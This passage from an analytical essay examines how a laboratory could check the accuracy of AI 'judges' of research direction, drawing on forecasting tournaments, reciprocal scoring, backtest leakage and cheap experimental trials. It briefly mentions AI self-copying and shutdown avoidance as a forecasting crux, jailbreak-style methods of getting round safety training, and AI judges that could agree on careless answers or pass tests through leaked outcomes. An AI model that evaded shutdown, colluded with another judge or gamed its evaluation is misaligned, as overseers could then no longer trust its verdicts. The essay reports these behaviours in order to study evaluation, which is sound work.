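Each score can be modeled as skill plus luck. If luck on the short-range questions is unrelated to luck on the long-range ones, it adds nothing to the covariance of the two scores but widens the spread of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so the extra spread shrinks it. Reliability is the variance of skill divided by the variance of the score, so luck in each score multiplies the correlation by the square root of that score's reliability.

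Suppose the true correlation between short-range and long-range judgment is 0.6, the short-range reliability is 0.5 and the long-range reliability is 0.2. The observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.19. The long-range reliability is low because few long-range questions resolve. If 38 independent questions give a reliability of 0.5, ten equally informative ones give only 0.21.

Let r be the observed correlation. The number of forecasters needed to detect it is approximately:

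n = 3 + (2.49/z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.19, that is about 170 forecasters. The table keeps the same reliabilities and varies the true correlation. Its last column shows how far above average a judge's long-range skill is likely to be if the judge's short-range score is one standard deviation above average.

| True correlation | Observed correlation | Forecasters needed | Expected lead in long-range skill |
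|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 690 | 0.21 standard deviations |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 170 | 0.42 standard deviations |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 75 | 0.64 standard deviations |

The last column matters most to a laboratory choosing a judge. With a true correlation of 0.6, a strong short-range record is useful, though the judge will probably keep less than half of its lead on long-range questions. A study of 50 forecasters would usually fail to detect the link, and the 25-year follow-up to Tetlock's forecasts had fewer than 50 participants.

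The formula assumes that luck at short range is unrelated to luck at long range. If AI progress stays surprisingly fast for a decade, anyone who expects fast progress will score well at both ranges, and the observed correlation may overstate the link between short-range and long-range skill. Adding forecasters wouldn't help, because they would all be scored on the same decade.

The shortcut relies on skill carrying over from months to years, and also from benchmark scores to choices between research directions. Suppose short-range skill on benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8 with long-range skill on benchmarks, which has a correlation of 0.7 with skill at strategic decisions. If short-range benchmark skill and strategic skill are related only through long-range benchmark skill, the correlation between the two is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

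### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt to measure the link between short-range and long-range accuracy is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Tetlock, ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast answers to 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* sets out a plan to compare the participants' accuracy on questions resolving by 2024, 2030 and 2050.

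The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants, but a post by Bridget Williams and the institute reverses the two numbers. Williams also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so her figures are probably right.

Experts and superforecasters differed widely on long-term risk. The median expert in a relevant field put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Few participants changed their minds over months of argument.

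The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
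| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology and overestimated its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

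The experts were more accurate on AI, and the superforecasters were more accurate on these two climate questions. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants led the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

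Yet individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend algorithm. According to the institute, the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A judge could therefore score well on such questions just by expecting things to go on as before.

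### What can 38 related questions show?

The AI results are some evidence that the experts understood AI better, but less than four independent outcomes would give, because all four depend on how fast AI models improved. The product of the four probabilities in the experts' column is about 65 times the product in the superforecasters' column, so if the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view by 65 to 1. If they amount to a single observation, the odds are only the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as 1.6 independent questions, and the odds are about 5 to 1.

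The same problem affects the whole set. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons, AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress. If these topics formed six equal groups with a correlation of 0.3 within each (both illustrative assumptions), the 38 questions would provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. In the IARPA tournament described earlier, the number of forecasts someone had made was a better guide than their estimated skill until about 40 questions had resolved.

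Questions about unlikely events add even less. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. The scores differ by only 0.0008, although the second forecaster thought the event was three times as likely.

The tie between superforecasters and experts is also weak evidence. A comparison of 89 people with 80 others can reliably detect only a lead of at least 0.38 standard deviations, about twice the gap the institute found. The institute also compared superforecasters with experts answering only in their own field, which leaves fewer people to compare. The experts might have come out ahead if more of the questions had been about AI and fewer about climate technology.

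### Accuracy and beliefs about the next century

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so the institute tested whether people with better short-range scores held different views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose views on long-term risk are most credible.

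These correlations compare forecasters' short-range accuracy with their long-range estimates, and since nobody knows which estimates are right, they don't measure whether skill carries over. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 3%, and skilled forecasters all say about 3% while unskilled ones give anything from 0.1% to 20%. The average estimate could be the same in both groups, so the correlation could be zero even though skill carried over. It would be more informative to check whether the forecasters with the best short-range records agree with each other more than the rest do.

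The result still rules out a strong tendency for skilled short-range forecasters to give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than less skilled ones. If all 169 participants had scores, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero would run from −0.15 to 0.15. The correlation between actual skill and estimated risk could then be no stronger than about 0.21 in either direction if the short-range scores had a reliability of 0.5, or about 0.34 if they had a reliability of 0.2.

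The link is weak partly because people with opposite views of the distant future often expect the same near future. A reader's comment on the tournament's announcement quotes the full report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least worried about AI. Two people who give the same short-range forecasts will get the same score on them, however many questions resolve.

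Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not especially extreme. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. If so, a forecaster who is careful on questions that resolve quickly may be less careful on those that don't. But the pattern could also arise without bias, because someone may sincerely expect little change for ten years and a great deal after that.

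Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will let the institute compare accuracy about two to three years ahead with accuracy about eight years ahead. Under the illustrative reliabilities used above, 169 forecasters would give almost exactly 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.6. The actual number of forecasters will probably be lower because some dropped out. Only 73 of the 89 superforecasters and seven of the 14 experts on biological risk completed the closing survey, according to Williams.

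### Looking for a question that would change both sides' minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find short-range questions that bear on long-range disagreements. It recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results.

Eleven participants were skeptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants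 who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. Most of these would resolve by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself without help and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer should on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

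Probability theory helps explain why good cruxes are so rare. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, the average gap between them afterwards must equal the gap now. They can expect a question to bring them closer only if they forecast its answer differently.

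In a hypothetical example, AI judge A gives interpretability a 70% chance of proving better than adversarial training, and AI judge B gives it 30%. The laboratory asks both judges about two experiments that will finish within a year.

| | Chance that the experiment works | A's estimate if it works | A's estimate if it fails | B's estimate if it works | B's estimate if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
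| First experiment | Both say 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Second experiment | A says 80%, B says 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 20% |

The first experiment will move both judges' estimates 20 points in the same direction, so they will still be 40 points apart. The second will leave them only 10 points apart whatever happens, and will also show which judge made the better forecast. A laboratory that wants to use short-range questions to choose between judges should look for questions like the second, even if it finds only a few.

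Such questions may not be the easiest to score. The institute found that AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, though often discussed, were not strong cruxes. The two sides also tended to want different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The institute says that even if one side turned out to be right about AI in 2030, how far to trust that side's estimate for 2100 would remain an open question.

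### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They suggest also testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgments. Reciprocal scoring, described earlier, does this without needing any outcome.

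Karger and colleagues (2021) recommend splitting people with strong records into two independent teams. Each person's reward depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, each person's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about what the other team will say.

But the reward can also keep forecasters agreeing on a careless answer. In one example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their numbers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Similarly, two AI judges that always chose the less ambitious option would get perfect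 scores from each other. Karger and colleagues avoid the careless outcomes in their example by assuming that at least one forecaster always does the serious work and that the others know this.

Their mathematical model shows when honesty pays. A forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize will report:

forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of others) / (α + π)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize for agreement. The model assumes that everyone receives independent, unbiased information, so a forecaster's own estimate is also what they expect others to say. But suppose a judge gives a research direction a 60% chance and expects everyone else to say 20%. If π is three times α, the judge will report (60% + 3 × 20%)/4, or 30%.

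Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy when one person has information that others may lack. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The forecaster can then safely use the article, because someone on that team has almost certainly found it. This doesn't work for 50 copies of one AI model, because they might all find the article or all miss it.

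In their first experiment, described earlier, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, that resolved within a month. Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes on the main measure of accuracy, but slightly worse on a measure that also counted the range of values people thought possible. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment was closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting a separate panel of superforecasters. The experiment therefore couldn't show what happens when two groups try to predict each other.

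The second experiment did use two such groups. In August 2020, two teams, each of about a dozen experienced forecasters, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were just under 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

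The teams agreed with each other but shared a large error about the number of deaths. Their ranking of policies may still have been good, since it depended on differences between forecasts. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place given to bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. The research was less favourable to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, though the studies defined such orders in different ways. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

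High reciprocal scores and high accuracy scores can also go to different people. In the 2022 tournament, participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk, but those who were most accurate on the resolved questions did not. This may be partly because people tend to assume others think as they do. In a tournament where most participants gave low estimates, that assumption would help those with typical views and hurt those with unusual ones, whether or not the typical views were right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

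### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's newest source of short-range forecasts, a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for individual panellists yet. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, it says it is looking forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters and seeing what they believe about other topics.

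The panellists' forecasts differ enough for scores to separate them. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, the median forecasts for 2030 were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best AI system to reach at least 60%. If AI progresses quickly, that quarter will probably also do well on other benchmark questions, so many correct forecasts might reflect one correct belief about the pace of progress. To distinguish skill from that belief, the institute could check whether the same people score best on questions where optimism about technology is a disadvantage, as it was for green hydrogen and carbon capture.

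The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports the panel's first new answers to a question from the summer of 2025, along with forecasts about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. When those questions resolve, the institute should score the early forecasts separately from the revised ones, because anyone can raise an estimate after a better model comes out.

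## Can judges be tested on past or quickly executed research choices instead?

A laboratory that can't wait for its own strategic decisions to resolve could test the judge on other questions. It could run a backtest, asking the judge about choices researchers made years ago while hiding the outcomes. It could run a quick trial of both options in a decision. It could also have AI models write hundreds of questions that resolve within months. These methods give answers much faster, but usually about smaller matters than the direction of a laboratory's research.

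### Predicting which published idea worked better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models and experts could tell which of two AI research ideas had performed better. Each pair consisted of competing methods from the same conference paper, such as two techniques for getting round a model's safety training. The paper had to compare the methods on at least three benchmarks, and the one that won on more benchmarks counted as better. The researchers used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. At least one idea in every test pair appeared after 1 June 2024, the official end date of the training data for their main model, GPT-4.1.

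| Predictor | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding earlier papers | 1,585 | about 52% |
| The same, after further training on past pairs | 1,585 | 77% |
| The trained system | 45 on language processing | 64.4% |
| Majority vote of five experts | The same 45 | 48.9% |
| The trained system | 33 involving unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The result on 1,585 pairs is far too good to be luck. The comparison with experts is less certain, since the system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs and the experts on 22. If their errors were independent, a lead of seven would be about 1.5 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An expert panel with a true accuracy of 60% would get 22 or fewer pairs right in about 9% of such tests. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, whereas a research director may think about a decision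 for weeks.

Always picking the newer idea might also do well on these pairs, because researchers seldom publish a new method that performs worse than the old ones. Wen and colleagues therefore measured the system's accuracy separately on pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where the older one won, and found little difference.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a larger set of 11,488 pairs built from public leaderboards. After training, a small 8-billion-parameter model was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the test didn't measure prediction of later research. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results reported in 2024 or later, the best trained model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored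 46%.

A score below 50% in these studies isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because both showed the model each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted it right only if it picked the better idea both times. A model that tosses a coin for every answer scores 25%, while one that chooses arbitrarily but picks the same idea both times scores 50%. If the best model had contradicted itself on 30% of the 705 pairs (an illustrative figure), it would have been right on 70% of the rest. A laboratory should therefore report separately how often its judge contradicts itself and how often its consistent verdicts are right.

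The 705 pairs also provide less evidence than 705 independent pairs would, because they came from only 46 leaderboards and one strong method on a leaderboard wins many pairs. With about 15 pairs per leaderboard and an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between pairs on the same leaderboard, they provide about as much information as 133 independent pairs.

### How outcomes leak into a backtest

A judge can do well in a backtest by remembering what happened. If it remembers the outcome in a share L of the cases and is otherwise right with probability p, its apparent accuracy is:

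apparent accuracy = L + (1 − L)p

A judge that remembers one outcome in five and flips a coin for the rest will be right 60% of the time. Large backtests make this problem worse because they can detect even the small advantage that comes from remembering a few outcomes. With 1,500 independent decisions, a judge that otherwise guesses needs to remember only about 6% of the outcomes to have an 80% chance of passing the usual test.

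*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways outcomes can leak. A model's published knowledge cutoff is unreliable, because developers publish it to warn users about stale answers and don't guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied having information about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They couldn't be sure this was a leak, because October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

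Search tools also leak later information, even when the user restricts them to old pages. Website owners update pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using newer data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A judge researching a choice from 2020 could likewise see papers from the winning side ranked first.

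The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a laboratory runs a backtest in 2026 and asks whether a new architecture will overtake the current one by 2035. If it includes only questions that have already resolved, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

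Research papers create a similar bias, because people write more about directions that succeeded. A laboratory that collects past decisions from the literature will find few in which both options failed, and its descriptions of the options may reflect which one won. It could reduce this bias by using proposals and planning documents written at the time and not edited since.

Unpublished results avoid most of these leaks. The 33 unpublished ideas in Wen's study had never appeared on the internet. The system's accuracy on them was 63.6%, compared with 77% on the published pairs. A system with a true accuracy of 77% would score that low about 6% of the time, so the drop could be bad luck. It could also mean that leakage had raised the 77%, or that the unpublished ideas, which were all about prompting, were harder to judge. The 33 pairs are too few to show that the system beats chance, because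 a random guesser that never contradicts itself would do at least as well 8% of the time.

### Models that know nothing after a fixed date

Telling a judge to ignore everything after 2021 doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is that recent. The paper proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims, checking the date of each, and basing the prediction only on claims that predate the cutoff. This would catch a judge that cites a later result, but it might miss one that cites only old evidence and uses knowledge of later events to decide which of it matters.

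A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a fixed date. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends strict publication cutoffs and filtering the training text by collection date. For example, a laboratory could train a judge and two debaters on text up to the end of 2020, give them research choices that people faced in early 2021, and score the verdicts against what was known five years later. Other groups will often have pursued the option that any one laboratory rejected, so their results may show how that option turned out, which the laboratory's own records can't.

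The laboratory would have to keep later knowledge out of every stage of training. Paleka and colleagues point out that a developer's cutoff date may apply only to the main body of training text, and that people's later ratings of the model's answers can leak a little information about the future. Practice problems written for the judge by today's models would leak much more.

Models with earlier knowledge cutoffs also make worse judges. When Wen and colleagues gave the same extra training to GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that it lacked both GPT-4.1's reasoning ability and its knowledge of recent research, and the experiment can't separate the two. The judge the laboratory wants to use has knowledge of recent research, so the laboratory can't test it this way. A good result for a related model with an earlier cutoff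 would support the training method and the debate format, but the laboratory would still have to assume that the newer judge is at least as good.

Even a perfect backtest would cover only one course of events. Many research choices in 2021 depended on the same question, whether larger models would keep improving. If a laboratory found 200 usable decisions from that year in ten groups of 20, with the illustrative correlation of 0.3 within each group, those decisions would provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, which is too few for an 80% chance of recognising a judge who is right 70% of the time.

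Some newer tests don't use outcomes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Researchers agreed with each other's preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 model agreed with them 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten points. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and checked how closely their proposals resembled what researchers published in 2026. Both tests measure whether a model shares researchers' opinions or habits, so a model that predicted a fashionable line of research would score well even if that research led to a dead end.

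### Carrying the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, show how much opinions can change once there are results to look at. They recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out, written either by an expert or by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before execution and again afterwards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a later paper on how research ideas develop, gives the average changes:

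| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, reviewers gave the AI ideas a higher average score for expected effectiveness than the human ideas, 6.00 to 4.83. After execution, the human ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13, though this gap was not statistically significant. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. A judge trained to predict the reviewers' initial scores would have favoured the AI ideas and seemed accurate until the experiments were run.

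Part of the fall may come from how the AI ideas were chosen. The system that wrote them produced 4,000 candidates per topic and ranked them in a tournament. If the ranking favored the same superficial qualities that impressed the reviewers, the winners would include many ideas that only looked good. A laboratory that asks an AI system for hundreds of research directions and has a judge pick the best runs the same risk.

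Random assignment is the most useful part of this design for testing a judge, because without it the best people might get the favourite ideas. But Si and colleagues compared two groups of ideas. To score individual verdicts, a laboratory would have to carry out both options in each decision.

### What two rejected papers can show

AI agents could make this cheaper if they could do the research themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "shadow evaluations". The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished conference paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. People who wrote the original paper then reviewed the result. The researchers did this for two papers, and the agent's versions scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, where both scores mean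 rejection.

Two failures are weak evidence about how often such agents fail. An agent that succeeded 30% of the time would fail twice in a row 49% of the time, and even a success rate of 77% is barely consistent with two failures at the 5% level. Ruling out a success rate of 50% at that level would take five failures in a row on unrelated questions. Before the results, twelve of the study's co-authors had estimated the chance of an acceptable paper, with a median of 30%, so the rejections should hardly have changed their minds.

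The two cases are better evidence of what agents can do and how they go wrong. The agents reviewed literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and one success is enough to show that something is possible. Nine of the 11 co-authors who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. How the agents chose between ideas also matters for quick trials. According to the logs, they started with hypotheses much like the original authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were weak. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one case with a different model and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

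A laboratory that has such an agent try two research directions might therefore learn which one survives a hasty test. Human judgment also affects the evaluation, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the question their own way. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and one of the agents' papers so that others can check the verdicts.

### What it would cost to try both options

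Small experiments are now very cheap. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments. Other AI agents then attempted every one, including those the proposing model ranked last. Proposing and running five experiments cost $15 to $24 on average. By contrast, researchers in Wen's study spent an average of 103.4 hours carrying out each unpublished idea.

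The table estimates the cost of validating a judge by trying both options in every decision. Validation takes 37 decisions for a judge who is right 70% of the time and 153 for one who is right 60% of the time. The estimates assume that each trial settles which option was better.

| Kind of trial | Both options, one decision | 37 decisions | 153 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small automated experiment | $6–10 | $230–350 | $940–1,460 |
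| Six-day agent project, without computing costs | up to $6,000 | up to $222,000 | up to $918,000 |
| Project by a human researcher | 207 hours | 7,650 hours | 31,600 hours |

At 1,800 working hours a year, the human projects would take one person about four years for 37 decisions, or nearly 18 years for 153. A large laboratory could afford any of these. The main obstacle is that the option that does better in a small trial may do worse in the long run.

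Let p be the probability that the judge picks the option that would prove better in the long run, and q the probability that a small trial does. If their errors are independent, the judge agrees with the trial when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For a judge who is right 70% of the time, the number of decisions needed grows quickly as the trials become less reliable.

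| How often the trial picks the better option | Judge's agreement with the trial | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 37 |
| 90% | 66% | 59 |
| 70% | 58% | 240 |
| 60% | 54% | 965 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

On these figures, a laboratory could make up for unreliable trials by running more of them, at least if each trial costs $10. But the calculation fails if the judge and the trials are wrong about the same decisions. A judge that favours whichever option gives quick results could predict 80% of the trials correctly and pass the test, even if quick results had nothing to do with long-run success. To find out how reliable its trials are, the laboratory would have to pursue both options to the end in a few dozen decisions, which is the evidence it lacked to begin with.

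Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its work on automated alignment research. It calls its quick evaluations of misalignment "only proxies" for the real problem, and it did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training.

Small trials can also be hard to interpret. In Kanke's study, each model set in advance the threshold its experiment had to pass. Four proposals tested the same hypothesis about one paper, and reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth required eight and failed. A laboratory should therefore fix one threshold for both options before the trial, and let neither debater choose it.

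Stopping large experiments early is another way to save money. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the settings and the first 20% of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. The best models predicted smooth curves well, but no method tested could reliably spot runs that would later fail. In one set of runs, a change to the code took effect only after the first 20%. Two models that read a description of the change ranked all 36 pairs of runs correctly, while picking the early leader was right 46% of the time. Because all 36 pairs came from one set of runs, they provide less evidence than 36 independent pairs would. Still, the result shows that an early lead can be uninformative when an option's benefit arrives late, as often happens with research directions.

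### Generating questions automatically

Trials test one decision at a time, but a judge could also answer many questions about events that will happen anyway. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system that produced 1,499 questions in under a week. AI agents started with 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, drafted 14,073 questions, and discarded about nine in ten as vague, trivial, duplicated or hard to resolve. The questions resolved within about three months, and other agents then looked up the answers.

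An expert checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that three had no valid answer and that the agents had made four mistakes. This took 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. Such mistakes distort a judge's measured accuracy only slightly. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a judge who is right 65% of the time will appear to be right 63.5% of the time.

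The harder problem is that none of the 12 topics was AI research; they included court cases, hurricanes and European regulation. About 71% of the answers were no, partly because large institutions rarely follow through on announcements within three months, so a judge could beat 65% accuracy by always answering no. The system's developers also left conditional questions ("if one thing happens, will another follow?") to future work, and choosing between two research directions requires one such question for each.

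A laboratory could write better questions from its own experiment plans. For instance, it could ask which of two training methods will score higher on a particular test next month, then read both results from its logs. If it listed the two methods in random order, a judge would gain no advantage by always giving the same answer.

### Do experiments and directions call for the same skill?

Suppose a judge answers 1,500 independent questions of this kind and gets 65% right. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/1,500), or about 1.2 percentage points. It would be 18 points with the seven effective observations that the imaginary laboratory gets from strategic decisions. But these questions measure how well the judge predicts whether an experiment will work, while the laboratory wants to know whether the judge can tell which direction deserves years of effort.

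The value of the 1,500 answers depends on how much a judge's accuracy on experiments typically differs from its accuracy on strategic decisions. The table shows how many independent strategic verdicts would be as informative as those answers. It assumes that a judge is equally likely to be more or less accurate on strategic decisions than on experiments.

| Typical gap between the two accuracies (illustrative) | 150 experiments | 1,500 experiments |
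|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 57 verdicts | 86 verdicts |
| 10 points | 20 verdicts | 22 verdicts |
| 20 points | 5.5 verdicts | 5.7 verdicts |

If the typical gap is ten points, the laboratory could learn more from 150 experiments than from several years of its own decisions, but almost nothing more from the next 1,350. If judges are usually worse at strategy than at experiments, as seems likely, even a very long record on experiments will make them look better at strategy than they are.

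Skill at judging experiments should overlap somewhat with skill at judging research directions. A direction consists largely of experiments, so a judge who can tell which ones will fail can also tell when a plan depends on one of them. The relevant knowledge also seems to carry over between tasks. The small model that Mule and colleagues trained on leaderboards got 67.5% of Wen's pairs right, although a different team had built that test in a different way. Resisting attractive but irrelevant features should also help a judge with both experiments and directions. Wen and colleagues found that elaborate mathematics often misled human experts when the idea didn't work, but misled their system less often. An elaborate research programme could mislead a laboratory in the same way.

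The opposing argument is that these tests take the research goal as given. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) points out that researchers must decide which branches or extensions to prioritise before they have a reliable short-term objective. In Wen's pairs, someone had already chosen the goal, the two methods and the benchmarks. Choosing between interpretability and adversarial training means deciding which goal matters more, which can't be settled by any benchmark score.

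Kanke's results suggest that, even within one small project, a model can be good at forecasting results without being good at picking the most valuable experiments. The models' forecasts of their own experiments were better than a base rate, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.240, but their rankings were much less useful. A model's top choice was the experiment that the AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment it had written first worked about as well. The experiments that went beyond the original paper in an unobvious way also passed their thresholds less often, so a laboratory that selected judges for predicting success might get judges that prefer safe, obvious work. However, AI models supplied all the labels, and a human panel might have valued the experiments differently.

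Large successes may also be especially hard to predict. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much each of 288 proposed changes would improve or worsen a program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas that could be analysed. That figure may overstate how well it would do on real decisions, because the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, whereas both options in a real decision are meant to help. The model's predictions explained about half of the variation in outcomes, and it typically predicted only about 60% of the size of a large change. A laboratory choosing a direction may care most about the small chance of a very large gain, where these predictions were weakest.

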